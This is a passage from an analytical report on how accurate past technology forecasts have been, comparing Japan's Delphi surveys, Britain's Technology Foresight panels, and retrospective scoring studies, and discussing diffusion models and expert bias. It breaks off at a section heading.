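The checking began with the 1992 survey, when evaluators looked back at the topics of 1971. Each later survey added one more old survey to the list. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, describes the check carried out in 2009, which covered the five surveys from 1971 to 1992 and their 4,320 topics. The twelve panels working on the new survey divided the topics among themselves and agreed on a verdict for each:

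- "Fully realised" means that the development described in the topic exists.
- "Partially realised" means that some of it exists, or that it exists on some readings of the topic but not on all.
- "Not realised" covers the rest, and the panel adds a reason.

The panels did not compare the predicted year with the actual one, because the actual year is often hard to determine. A topic predicted for 1980 that arrived in 2005 therefore counts as a success. The headline figure of about 70% measures whether things happened eventually and gives little indication of whether the experts knew when they would.

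The figures come from *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査*, in which the Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所) compared each survey's results at its first check, 17 or 18 years after publication. The institute has long worked on the surveys with NISTEP. The last column is calculated by giving half a point for partial realisation.

| Survey | Checked | Fully | Partially | Not | Partial counted as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
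| 1971 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 46% |
| 1977 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 52.5% |
| 1982 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% | 45.5% |
| 1987 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% | 43.5% |
| 1992 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 39% |

The share of topics judged fully realised fell by almost two-thirds over the five surveys, and the combined rate stayed up only because more topics were judged partly realised. The decline may reflect harder questions rather than worse forecasting. In the 1971 survey, 24% of the topics were short-term, covering roughly the next ten years, compared with under 2% in the 1992 survey. The institute also points out that the few 1992 topics that came true were ones the experts had rated as important, whereas many of the important 1971 topics had not come true.

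The judges may have changed as well. The 1977 topics scored 84% in 1994, but Cuhls (2016), in *Shaping the Future*, gives their rate as 68%, alongside 69% for 1971, 73% for 1982 and 66% for 1987. These figures must date from 2004 or later, because nobody had checked the 1987 survey before then. Technologies that have been realised seldom stop being so, so most of the drop from 84% to 68% must come from stricter judges or a different reading of the topics. An error of that size is nearly as large as the fall in full realisation in the table.

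### How generous is "partially"?

The judges' generosity is clearest in 13 topics from 1992 that they thought in 2009 had come true more than five years early. All 13 were only partially realised. One was space tourism, which by then meant seven private passengers who had paid to visit the International Space Station. Another was artificial intelligence that mimics the brain's thought processes, which experts had expected in 2017. A third was that human efforts would help bring the Earth's heat budget into balance. Few officials in 1992 would have accepted the world of 2009 as a match for these predictions.

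Yokoo draws a different lesson from the same list, warning against assuming that a medical advance must be far off because experts say so. Nine of the 13 topics concern biology or medicine, and judges marked 29 of the 46 life-science topics forecast for after 2010 as at least partly realised by the end of 2009. The warning is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak if the judges gave partial credit easily.

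未来工学研究所's *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2022) summarises a later reassessment of the 1992, 1997 and 2001 surveys, which NISTEP paid for. It covered 1,596 topics: 1,065 from the 2001 survey, 384 that appeared only in the 1997 survey, and 147 from the 1992 survey that earlier judges had marked as not realised. Researchers first searched press releases and news reports for evidence. They sent the unclear topics to NISTEP's network of experts, and people with experience of earlier surveys made the final judgements. Again, about 70% of the topics were judged fully or partially realised.

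This procedure is better than a vote among panel members because the researchers had to find evidence that a development existed. But their rules gave partial credit to a topic with an unclear definition if it had come true "to some extent", which raises the rate. The scorecard used here leaves such topics unscored. Where the 2001 panels had raised the target of a 1997 topic, the researchers judged only the harder version, which lowers the rate.

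Cuhls thinks that counting realisations is the wrong test, because a useful survey may lead a government to drop a technology. This doesn't make the predicted dates more credible, because a survey can also lead a government to support a technology. According to Cuhls, Japanese ministries used the first survey's results to signal to companies in 1972 that they should bet on the fax machine. When a ministry backs the technologies on its own list, it raises the realisation rate even if nobody foresaw how they would develop.

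### Realised, but in how many homes?

Only the topics about widespread use are relevant to diffusion. They made up 19% of topics in the 1971 survey, 31% in 1982 and 27% in 1992. Most of the other topics needed only a working prototype or a first product to come true. The institute found widespread-use topics the hardest to judge because they depend on social conditions, and many were classed as "partially realised".

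By 2009, 17 years after the 1992 survey, more than six in ten of its forecasts of widespread use had not fully come true, and probably many more. According to the published totals, judges that year marked 10% of all the survey's topics as fully realised. Widespread-use topics made up 27% of the total, so even if they accounted for every fully realised topic, only 37% of them (10 / 27) had fully come true. If full realisation was spread evenly over the stages, the figure is 10%.

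Later surveys ask for two dates, including one for use in society, but that date doesn't always measure diffusion. In 2014 NISTEP defined it as the time when a product or service becomes available or the time when it spreads. These can be decades apart, and respondents could answer with either in mind.

A Japanese prediction could be counted as having come true even if it was years late. In 1971 experts expected a worldwide real-time system for booking transport and large hotels by 1980, and direct access to foreign databanks by 1987. In 1987 they expected a nationwide exchange for second-hand goods to be in widespread use by 1994. Yokoo lists all of these among the topics that came true. The uses did arrive, but Yahoo opened its Japanese auction site only in 1999, five years after the exchange was expected to be in widespread use. Experts in the 1992 survey were closer on timing when they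 predicted widespread use of an online library of books, pictures and films in 2005, the year YouTube opened.

### Which fields did well, and why topics failed

Topics on the environment, safety, medicine and biology had high combined rates. Information technology had a high rate of full realisation. Transport and energy did badly throughout. Topics that experts expected in the near future came true more often than distant ones.

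The panels in 2009 and the researchers in 2022 used the same five reasons to explain failed predictions: technical difficulty, social problems, cost, a rival technology and low demand. Technical difficulty was the most common, and accounted for more than three-quarters of the failures in medicine. Cost mattered about as much as technical difficulty in energy, transport, construction and space. In communications, about 30% of the failures from the 1987 and 1992 surveys came from a rival technology, according to the Japanese original of Yokoo's article, *過去の予測調査に挙げられた科学技術は実現したのか* (横尾, 2010).

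Social problems and low demand accounted for a larger share of the failures in the 1971 and 1977 surveys, which included more topics about society. Once the panels wrote more topics about laboratory science, laboratory problems were bound to explain more of the failures. The dominance of technical reasons therefore doesn't mean that technical problems are usually what holds back diffusion.

Some predictions were judged to have failed because they named a particular technology. The 1992 experts expected an international ISDN network, a digital telephone system, to connect almost every country by 2004. The panel marked this as a failure because a rival technology had replaced ISDN, although people could by then send data to almost any country over the internet. A prediction about solar cells failed for the same reason. The 1987 and 1992 surveys specified large panels of amorphous silicon, a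 cheap thin film, that would convert more than 20% of sunlight into electricity. These never arrived, but ordinary silicon panels spread. In 2009 the new expert panels removed the name of the material from the topic.

Some failures simply moved. Each survey contained a topic on preventing the spread of cancer through the body:

| Survey | Predicted year | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1993 | 16 |
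| 1982 | 1999 or 2003 | 17 or 21 |
| 1987 | 2002 or 2005 | 15 or 18 |
| 1992 | 2007 or 2011 | 15 or 19 |

Two panels asked about it in the later three surveys, so there are two dates. In 2009 experts expected a drug to exist by 2023 and to be in general clinical use by 2032. When a forecast date stays 15 to 20 years away for three decades, a planner can infer that experts think the problem is solvable but can't see the solution yet. The forecast for city-wide traffic control slipped in the same way, from 1983 to 2003.

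Panels repeat such topics, so the 4,320 verdicts are not independent. One unsolved problem can count as a failure five times, and a success can also count more than once.

### The British panels

The British government wanted its Technology Foresight Programme to tie public science spending more closely to wealth creation and quality of life, according to POST, Parliament's science office. The programme's panels wrote statements for a Delphi survey modelled partly on Japan's. *The UK technology foresight programme* (Brandes, 2009) assessed the experts' estimates for three of the panels. The experts had expected about two-thirds of the statements to come true by 2004, but only a fraction had by 2006.

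Two-thirds is too high a standard. If the dates were medians, even a perfectly judged date would give its statement only about an even chance of coming true in time. With good forecasts, at least a third of all the statements would then have come true by 2004, and more by 2006. A result well below that is a failure on timing, though a smaller one than a comparison with two-thirds suggests.

Japan's rate of 70% doesn't show that its experts were better, mainly because the two checks answer different questions. Take an invented survey whose dates are spread evenly over the next 15 years, so that two-thirds fall within the first ten. Assume that every development arrives, but eight years late. After 12 years, only the statements due in the first four years have come true:

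4 / 15 = 27%

The figure is 67% (10/15) after 18 years and 100% after 23 years, although the forecasters' error is the same in each case. Brandes checked the British predictions after 12 years, while the Japanese panels in 2009 checked predictions made 17 to 38 years earlier. An official in 2004 who needed to know what was in use that year would have learned more from a check like the British one.

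Much of the remaining difference between the Japanese and British results comes from giving credit for partly realised topics. After 17 years, 10% of the Japanese topics from 1992 were fully realised, and by that standard the Japanese record would not count as a success either. The Japanese judges were also mostly assessing their own profession's earlier work, which may have made them more lenient.

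The British panels expected two-thirds of their statements to come true within ten years, whereas under 2% of the topics in the 1992 Japanese survey fell in the short-term group. Either the British panels wrote much easier statements or their experts were more optimistic. Optimism seems the better explanation, since so few of the statements came true. The British result comes from only three panels and may not hold for the whole survey, whose fields moved at very different speeds.

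Britain left the Delphi survey out of its next foresight cycle and used websites, workshops and a "knowledge pool" instead, according to *Review and Analysis of National Foresight* (2003). Britain, unlike Japan, therefore had no new panels that could be given the old statements.

### Topics that nobody wrote

A realisation rate covers only the topics on the survey's list, so a technology the panels overlooked can't lower it. Artificial intelligence gives some idea of how much this matters. In *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, 岸本 and 富澤 (2025) searched the roughly 10,000 topics NISTEP now has on file for "AI" and its Japanese equivalent. They found 122, distributed as follows.

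| Survey | 1987 | 1992 | 1997 | 2001 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI topics | 13 | 14 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 29 | 44 |

The survey published in 2010 had no such topics, two years before neural networks transformed image recognition. The search misses topics that describe similar machines in other words, so the experts didn't necessarily overlook the whole field. Still, the number of topics rises and falls a few years after enthusiasm does, because panels choose topics that their own field is already discussing.

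The scores below are judgements of each set of forecasts as a whole, though those on use for Japan and on timing for Britain are based on the published checks.

| Forecast | Use | Extent | Timing | Route | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, five surveys, 1971–1992 | Partly right | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |
| Britain, three panels, 1994 | Partly right | Cannot be scored | Wrong | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |

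Japan's entry for timing is blank because its evaluators never compared the predicted years with the actual ones. A partial test would be possible, because they have a predicted date for every topic and the actual year is easy to find for developments such as auction sites or passenger flights into space.

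## Which forecasting methods have the best record?

Expert panels supplied every date in the Japanese and British surveys, so the results can't show whether another method would have done better. Comparing methods requires scoring forecasts made in different ways by the same rule. The US Department of Defense paid the Tauri Group, a consultancy, to build a benchmark for new forecasting tools.

### Trends against experts

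Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, reported the consultancy's first results, from 310 forecasts that they could check. They counted a forecast as a success if the predicted year was off by no more than 30% of the forecast horizon, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

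Of the nine forecast attributes tested, including the maturity of the technology and the type of publication, only the method and the horizon made a statistically significant difference. Experts named the most events that eventually happened, while methods that extend a numerical series, such as a price, predicted dates most accurately. This makes sense because an expert may know that a laboratory is close to a working device without knowing how long funding and manufacturing will take, whereas a price series already reflects the usual delays.

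The Tauri Group then enlarged the sample, taking 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and verifying 1,055 of them, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Numerical trends again did best, and six of the eight methods beat a random guess.

The company, by then renamed Bryce, ran a third study for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, kept the 30% rule but included only forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, and added subjects such as population and the economy. Mullins drew forecasts from 16 well-known reports and used 423 of those forecasts in the statistical analysis. The table is based on Mullins's counts and leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

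| Method | Forecasts | Event happened at all | Happened near the predicted date | Average miss, if it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 67% | 49% | 5.4 years |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 69% | 42% | 7.3 years |
| Models | 107 | 59% | 38% | 5.0 years |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 50% | 31% | 6.7 years |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 33% | 17% | 10.1 years |

Trend methods outperformed experts again, but in this study the experts were also worst at predicting which events would happen at all, which they had done best in the first study. Nearly all their forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Delphi survey, which asked about developments like weather control and fusion power. Nobody had a data series for those. Analysts can extend a trend only where one exists, so trend methods probably owe part of their advantage to being used on easier questions.

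Quantitative trends have a better record than models only because of one document, NASA's *Outlook for Space*. It contributed 28 trend forecasts, of which 19 succeeded, out of 38 successes for the method overall. Without it, the success rate for quantitative trends falls to about 38%, the same as for models.

Mullins also concluded that every method beat a random guess, which would succeed 21% of the time. The first four methods in the table did, but expert opinion scored 17%. Mullins's test assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing and looked for evidence against that. Failing to find such evidence in 58 forecasts doesn't show that the experts did better than guessing.

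### Scores from 14% to 76%

Other researchers have scored whole lists of long-range forecasts, with very different results.

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight technologists graded each one from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), and an average of 2 or lower counted as accurate. Cheap long-distance communication and the pervasive use of computers in business got the best grades. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst.

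*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five publications of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior civilian scientists in the US Army judged the forecasts, giving partial credit for those that were partly right. A technology counted if someone in any advanced country had built and tested a full system, put it on sale, or used it, even experimentally. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) still put the accuracy at "76% or better".

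In *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?* (2009), Andy Hines checked 107 forecasts from a 1997 book about life in 2025 that he had written with Joseph Coates and John Mahaffie. He checked them 16 years before the book's target date.

| Study | Forecasts | What counted | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues, horizons over 10 years | Part of the 310 | Event within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
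| Mullins, horizons of 10 years or more | 423 | Event within 30% of the horizon | 36% |
| Albright | 100 | Judges' average of "good" or better | 45% |
| Hines | 107 | "On track" for 2025 | 66% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | Built, on sale or in trial use by 2020 | 76% |

Much of the difference in reported accuracy comes from the scoring rules. Kott and Perconti accepted anything that existed by 2020, so a forecast still counted as correct if the device arrived fifteen years early. Mullins would have marked that forecast as a failure. Kott and Perconti also deleted qualifiers such as "if sufficient progress is made", which made the forecasts easier to grade but bolder than their writers intended. Like the consultancy, they excluded statements too vague to assess.

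Hines's score was partly a new forecast, because "on track" meant that he still expected the event by 2025. That year has passed, and on today's evidence he was right about effective machine translation and artificial intelligence as an aid to professionals. But he also marked three events as on track that didn't happen: harvesting Antarctic icebergs for water, fuel cells as a predominant source of power, and universal online voting in rich countries. Estonia does, however, let every voter cast a national ballot online. These examples suggest that 66% was too high, though they aren't a full recount.

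The difficulty of the questions also affects the score. State of AI Report's *Predictions* gives the annual artificial intelligence review a self-assessed score of 57% on 69 predictions for the following year, counting partial hits as half. The review deliberately predicts unlikely events, since a prediction that nothing unusual will happen is usually right but tells the reader little. Its score therefore isn't evidence that forecasting one year ahead is harder than forecasting twenty-five.

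Kahn and Wiener's list also has no baseline, because, as Muehlhauser (2016) points out in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the listed innovations were. It is easier to show that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates, but about 45% came true.

### Does accuracy fall with the horizon?

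In the first Tauri Group study, about 38% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer-range ones. In Mullins's study, the success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 37% beyond that, and the differences were not statistically significant.

Long-range forecasts succeeded more than twice as often in the second study, probably because of how the documents were chosen. Open Philanthropy picked its reports partly for their analytical rigour, while the earlier sample came from a much wider range of publications. The extra subjects in the second study don't explain the difference, since technology forecasts alone scored 37%. It also can't be explained by accuracy falling mostly in the first decade and then levelling off. If the choice of documents is the reason, the quality of the work may matter as much as the number of years ahead.

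The 30% rule also understates how much accuracy falls at longer horizons. A five-year forecast has to come within 18 months of the right date, whereas a thirty-year forecast for 2000 succeeds if the event happens at any time from 1991 to 2009. The second forecast would be far less useful to a ministry planning a network or training doctors, though both count as one success.

### Why computing forecasts did better

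About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communication came true, compared with less than half in every other field. Kott and Perconti found a similar gap. Forecasts about sensing, communication and command had an average accuracy score of 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Fye and colleagues also found better results for computers and robots, but could not explain why from their data.

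Albright's explanation is that computing capacity was already rising steadily in 1967 while its cost fell. When a trend is steep, misjudging its speed throws a forecast off by fewer years. Suppose an application becomes practical once computing is 1,000 times cheaper. If a forecaster expects the price to halve every two years but it halves every two and a half, the application becomes practical after 25 years instead of 20. Now suppose a physical technology must become ten times cheaper and improves by 3% a year, which takes 78 years. A forecaster who assumes 3.75% expects it after 63. Both forecasts overestimate the pace by a quarter, but the first is off by five years and the second by fifteen.

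Steep trends don't guarantee precise dates, however. Hines found that information technology had often moved faster than his team expected and genetics more slowly. Kott and Perconti's criteria may also favour information systems, because a new sensor network is cheaper to build and test than a new kind of tank.

The trend explanation accounts less well for everyday use. Genome sequencing became cheaper even faster than computing, but doctors still don't routinely use genetic risk tests for common diseases.

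### Too early, too late and Amara's law

Amara's law is the saying that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. It is usually credited to Roy Amara, who was president of the Institute for the Future when its researchers forecast household videotex.

Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too early as too late. Mullins plotted the errors against forecast horizons of ten years or more and found no trend. In that sample, 236 of the predicted events had happened, on average about a year earlier than forecast.

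But an event that hasn't happened has no date, so this calculation leaves out the other 187 forecasts. Some of them concerned quantities, such as economic growth, that came out different from the forecast. When the missing event is a new device, however, the forecast was too early by an unknown number of years, and leaving it out makes forecasters look less optimistic than they were. For example, the expert forecasts, nearly all from the 1964 survey, look too cautious because the 19 events that happened came an average of six years earlier than forecast. But the other 39 events had not happened by the time of the check.

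Amara's law could still hold for effects, even if forecast dates are not consistently too early or too late. Someone who expects steady growth will expect too much in the early years of an S-curve and too little later, as in the example of the invented household device. Some real forecasts fit the first half of the law, including those of telecommuting in 2002 and genetic risk tests in 2010. The FAA's forecast from about 2011 erred in the other direction, and was almost twenty times too low for drones in 2020.

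The second half of the law, that people underestimate technology in the long run, is harder to test because people apply it to technologies that eventually succeeded, not to failures such as videotex terminals. The law also doesn't define the length of the short run, so forecasters can't use it to correct a particular date. It is still a sensible reason to look at a technology again after a disappointing decade.

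### From technical events to everyday use

Most of the forecasts in these studies are about whether a technology will exist, not how many people will use it. Kott and Perconti deliberately left out adoption, arguing that it reflects market conditions as well as a technology's maturity. That is reasonable for an army choosing research projects, but market conditions are much of what a forecaster of daily life needs to predict.

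*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions with what followed. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. General technical expertise helped only slightly, and expertise in the specific field did not help. A textbook chapter, *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, breaks down Wise's results by field, with accuracy ranging from 18% for 22 forecasts about housing to 78% in the best field.

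The closest official test comes from medicine. The UK's National Horizon Scanning Centre warned the health service about new drugs and devices that might have a large impact. *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (Simpson, Hyde and colleagues, 2004) compared these warnings with experts' views of the actual impact three to five years later. The centre had flagged 71% of the high-impact technologies (its sensitivity) and correctly passed over 73% of the rest (its specificity).

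Those figures sound good, but only 14% of the flagged technologies went on to have a large impact. The reason is that few technologies do. The published figures imply that about 6 in every 100 did. Of those 6, the centre would have flagged 4, along with 25 of the other 94:

4 / (4 + 25) ≈ 14%

The centre's predictions were right 73% of the time. Predicting no impact for every technology would have been right 94% of the time, but would have missed all those that did have an impact. Of the technologies the centre passed over, 98% had no impact. Its warnings were therefore useful for narrowing a long list, but poor at predicting the impact of individual technologies.

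Simpson and colleagues add that the warnings may have reduced some impacts, since the system is partly meant to control how fast technologies spread. The sample was also small, so the sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 92%, a range consistent with five correct warnings out of seven.

TechCast, William Halal's forecasting project, has produced a more encouraging result. It asks experts when a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrial countries. Kott and Perconti cite Halal's finding that the average error for forecasts ten years ahead was between three years in one direction and one year in the other. These forecasts suit the question of diffusion because they predict adoption. But Halal was assessing his own project, and he relied on expert opinion to decide whether technologies had reached 30%.

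### What a diffusion curve needs

In 1969 the marketing researcher Frank Bass published a model that forecasts adoption directly. In each period, people who haven't yet bought a product buy it either on their own initiative, perhaps after seeing an advertisement, or because others already have it:

n = (p + q × N/m) × (m − N)

Here n is the number of new buyers in the period, N is the number who have already bought, and m is the number who will ever buy. The coefficient p measures independent purchases and q measures imitation. Multiplying out the brackets gives

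n = pm + (q − p)N − (q/m)N²

The effect of the final market size, m, can be separated from the effects of p and q only through the last term, which is tiny while N is small. For example, a product that will end up in 30% of households, with p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, has the same first two terms as one that will reach 60%, with p = 0.015 and q = 0.365.

| Households that already have it | New buyers, 30% market | New buyers, 60% market |
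|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.55% of households | 1.58% of households |
| 15% | 3.30% of households | 4.78% of households |

At 2%, the difference in sales is under 2%, which ordinary errors in the data would hide. At 15% it is 45%, but sales of the first product have already peaked by then. Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis found in 1997 that sales of new household goods in the post-war United States typically took off when about 1.7% of households owned one, some six years after launch. The Bass model therefore has the same weakness as the logistic curve, because it is hardly possible to tell a niche product from a common one using the data available at take-off. Bass and two colleagues conceded in 1990 that by the time there is enough data for reliable estimates, it is too late to use the estimates for forecasting.

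Before a product takes off, analysts can borrow the Bass model's innovation and imitation coefficients (p and q) from a similar product and estimate the market size (m) from a survey, but the result depends on which product they choose. Analysts who used Minitel's figures for Viewtron would have forecast millions of users, because the coefficients don't show that the French state gave Minitel terminals away.

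Forecast curves can also look like data when they only show expert opinion. OTA's analysts relied on opinion for their 1982 S-curves for electronic mail because they had no sales figures to fit.

### The sceptics

Harold Sackman, a researcher at RAND, attacked the Delphi method, which RAND had developed, in *Delphi Assessment* (1974). He argued that Delphi surveys ignored the ordinary standards of social science. Their organisers chose experts without defining whom they represented, asked ambiguous questions and rarely checked whether a second panel would give the same answers. Because panellists were anonymous, nobody had to answer for a careless opinion. Above all, he thought that showing panellists the group's answer pressured them to agree, and that organisers then presented this agreement as evidence. He recommended dropping conventional Delphi until someone had validated it scientifically.

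Joseph Coates, who later co-wrote the book that Hines checked, replied in 1975 that Delphi was a last resort for problems too complex for any adequate model, and that Sackman expected too much of it. Peter Goldschmidt accepted that many Delphi studies were poor, but objected that this didn't discredit the method itself. The best reply is a 1999 review by Gene Rowe and George Wright of experiments comparing Delphi groups with other ways of getting judgments from similar people. Delphi was more accurate than a simple average of first answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two. It was more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one. But many of these experiments used students and questions whose answers the researchers could look up, which is very different from asking when farm robots will arrive.

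Sackman's point about agreement has held up well, since the second round of Japan's 2014 survey mostly narrowed the range of answers. The evidence of accuracy he demanded is still largely missing for long-range technology forecasts. The 17% in Mullins's table comes from too few surveys to settle the matter.

The scoring is also open to doubt because the graders often had an interest in the result or knew the forecasters. Hines gave his own forecasts an average of 4.05 out of 5, while more than a dozen fellow futurists gave them 3.42. A deeper problem is that the scores leave out some forecasts and all missed technologies. The consultancy's analysts could verify the outcomes of only about half of the usable forecasts in the 2012 study and 57% in the 2018 one. None of the studies in the table of scores counted the technologies that forecasters missed. Kott and Perconti call this a more serious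 limitation than the subjectivity of their judges, because a surprise can hurt an army as much as a false alarm.

Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* lists these accuracy studies and finds that they share many weaknesses. Open Philanthropy had commissioned Mullins's study to avoid these weaknesses, but found its results hard to learn from too.

Mullins's team looked for at least two independent sources for each outcome and usually had a second analyst do any further checking. Their comparison with guessing changed little until the 30% window moved by about 20 points. Kott and Perconti asked at least four people to judge every forecast. Such checks reduce careless grading, but they can't recover the forecasts that nobody could verify. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, defend forecasting in *Persistent Forecasting of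 Disruptive Technologies* (2010) by arguing that a forecast can succeed without being accurate. John Vanston, chairman of the consultancy Technology Futures, makes the same argument, but it doesn't help anyone choose between methods.

These doubts weaken the percentages more than the ranking of methods. Numerical trends ranked first in three studies by the same consultancy, and Mullins cites earlier work in business and psychology that agrees. In that earlier work, J. Scott Armstrong found that forecasts from groups deliberating together were markedly less accurate than averages of separate opinions, and Robert Carbone and colleagues found that experts who adjusted quantitative forecasts made them worse. A ministry with several years of adoption data should therefore be slow to let a committee revise the trend. Without such data, it would do better to collect its experts' answers separately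 than to have them deliberate as a group.

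## Does it matter who commissions and writes the report?

Officials mostly ignore the advice to trust trends over experts. Sylak-Glassman, Williams and Gupta (2016), in *Current and Potential Use of Technology Forecasting Tools in the Federal Government*, interviewed staff at 11 US federal bodies. Almost all relied heavily on experts, and many relied on nothing else. They used computer models, if at all, to back up the experts. One interviewee pointed out that nobody can question a model or hold it responsible for a bad forecast, which matters to an analyst who has to defend the forecast to a superior.

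The choice of method therefore depends partly on the institution. Accuracy could depend on what the sponsor wanted, who supplied the judgements, whether anyone revises the forecast on a schedule, and whether anyone scores it later. "None known" in the table means that no systematic comparison with outcomes is known.

| Body | What the sponsor wanted | Who supplied the judgements | Scheduled revision | Later scoring |
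|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND and SRI, for the National Intelligence Council | Security assessments | In-house specialists | No | None known |
| OTA | Advice to Congress | Staff, contractors, outside panels | No | None known |
| IPTS | Advice to EU institutions | In-house researchers, outside experts | No | None known |
| FAA | Planning for its own work | In-house forecasters, industry | Yearly | By the FAA, mostly one year ahead |
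| NISTEP | Research priorities | Thousands of experts | About every five years | By later expert panels |
| UK Technology Foresight, 1994 | Wealth creation, quality of life | 15 panels and a survey | Format changed each cycle | Three panels, by one researcher |
| UK Foresight since 2002 | Evidence for ministries | Commissioned academics | No | Influence only |
| National Horizon Scanning Centre | Early warning for the NHS | Staff and outside experts | Continuous | Published test in 2004 |
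| Institute for the Future | Social effects of videotex | Its own researchers | No | None known |
| US Department of Transportation | Less traffic and fuel use | Analysts using a consultant's curve | No | None known |
| US genome institute (Collins) | Explaining its research to doctors | The institute's head | No | By critics, 20 years later |
| AUVSI | The case for opening airspace | Two economists | No | None known |
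| Royal Society, Human Genetics Commission, House of Lords | Advice on medical policy | Appointed members taking evidence | No | None known |

### The sponsor's question

A sponsor decides what the experts look at. Security appears as a driver far more often than convenience in the 58 biometrics studies, most of which date from the years after the 2001 attacks. The National Intelligence Council wanted to know which countries would gain from new technology, so RAND's researchers assessed each country's scientific capacity, and they badly underestimated how fast poorer countries would take up phones. In both cases the sponsor's interest drew attention away from ordinary buyers.

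The same narrowing can make a report more accurate on the subject its sponsor cares about. A civil liberties committee asked for the 2005 biometrics report, which was right about the need for new law. The intelligence council's contractors were right that criminals would exploit connected objects. OTA is an exception, since Congress asked it about the Postal Service and got a poor forecast of the Postal Service's workforce.

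Dividing up the subject has similar effects. The Royal Society's council, in *Technology foresight*, its 1995 comment on the British programme, called the choice of the 15 panels arbitrary and worried that topics falling between them had received too little attention. It also complained that the organisers had pressed panels for conclusions before anyone had fully analysed the data.

Sponsors occasionally intervene more directly. Dunleavy, Bastow and Tinkler (2008), in *The impact and value of the Foresight research programme*, found a few cases in which researchers felt pressure to choose particular academics or change the tone of politically sensitive findings. Most of the researchers thought this came with working for government. Some people on the edges of the projects also complained that lead researchers called on favoured colleagues and that this made the results unimaginative, but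 the reviewers found this hard to substantiate.

### Experts on their own field

In *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (2002), Tichy used Delphi surveys from Germany (1993) and Austria (1998) to ask whether the best-informed respondents give the best answers. Respondents who claimed more knowledge were more optimistic, and the top specialists underestimated how hard it would be to get a technology to work and to get people to use it. Respondents in business were more optimistic than those in universities or public administration, particularly about realisation and the chances of leading the market.

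This doesn't prove that the specialists were wrong, because many of the predicted dates were still in the future in 2002. Tichy was mainly comparing groups of respondents with one another, and the less expert ones may have been too gloomy. But the British panels' dates did turn out much too early, and Wise's study of older American predictions found that expertise in the field didn't improve accuracy. Tichy recommends mixing specialists with less expert people of different backgrounds, which is easier in a large survey than in a small committee.

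Psychologists have several explanations for such optimism. *Expert biases in technology foresight* (Bonaccorsi, Apreda and Fantoni, 2020) applies this research to foresight. The biases it covers include the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take; the false consensus effect, the tendency to overestimate how many others share one's views; and desirability bias, the tendency to think an event likelier because one wants it. Philipp Ecken, Tobias Gnatzy and Heiko von der Gracht found in 2011 that Delphi panellists gave higher probabilities to developments they considered desirable. This may partly be sound reasoning, since desirable technologies also attract more money.

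Few studies check foresight reports directly against outcomes. *Expert forecast and realized outcomes in technology foresight* (Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues, 2019) compared a foresight study of medical devices with outcomes five years later. The experts had expected some technologies that didn't arrive and missed others that did, so optimism can't be the only problem. The paper attributes the errors to experts' difficulty in thinking about what a device has to do separately from any particular design. Japan's surveys show the same weakness in their failed topics on ISDN and amorphous silicon, where people got the function from a different technology.

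### When a place on the list is worth money

In May 1995 the British government added a three-year, £40 million fund to Technology Foresight for joint projects on the programme's priorities. More than 500 groups applied in the first round and 24 succeeded, according to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Science Shaping the Future?* (1997). An older scheme for joint research also began to fund only foresight priorities. Nanotechnology was not among the priorities, which seemed to be a "fatal handicap" when its researchers sought support.

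The new fund came after the survey, but the government had already said in 1993 that the programme would guide spending, so panel members had reason to present their own fields as important and close to market. They admitted that the process for setting priorities was somewhat subjective and depended on who sat on the panel. The Royal Society's council said anecdotal evidence suggested that some findings served a single organisation's interests. Neither source shows that anyone changed a forecast date to win money.

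Other forecasters with something to gain were also too hopeful. Collins ran the institute that paid for much of the American genome research, AUVSI represents the drone industry, and Nilles made a living from telecommuting. The FAA sells no drones, yet its 2016 forecasts of drone sales were also far too high. This may be partly because it relied on a market consultancy, so an industry's enthusiasm can reach a report through its data even when the writers are neutral.

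### Forecasters who regulate, fund or buy

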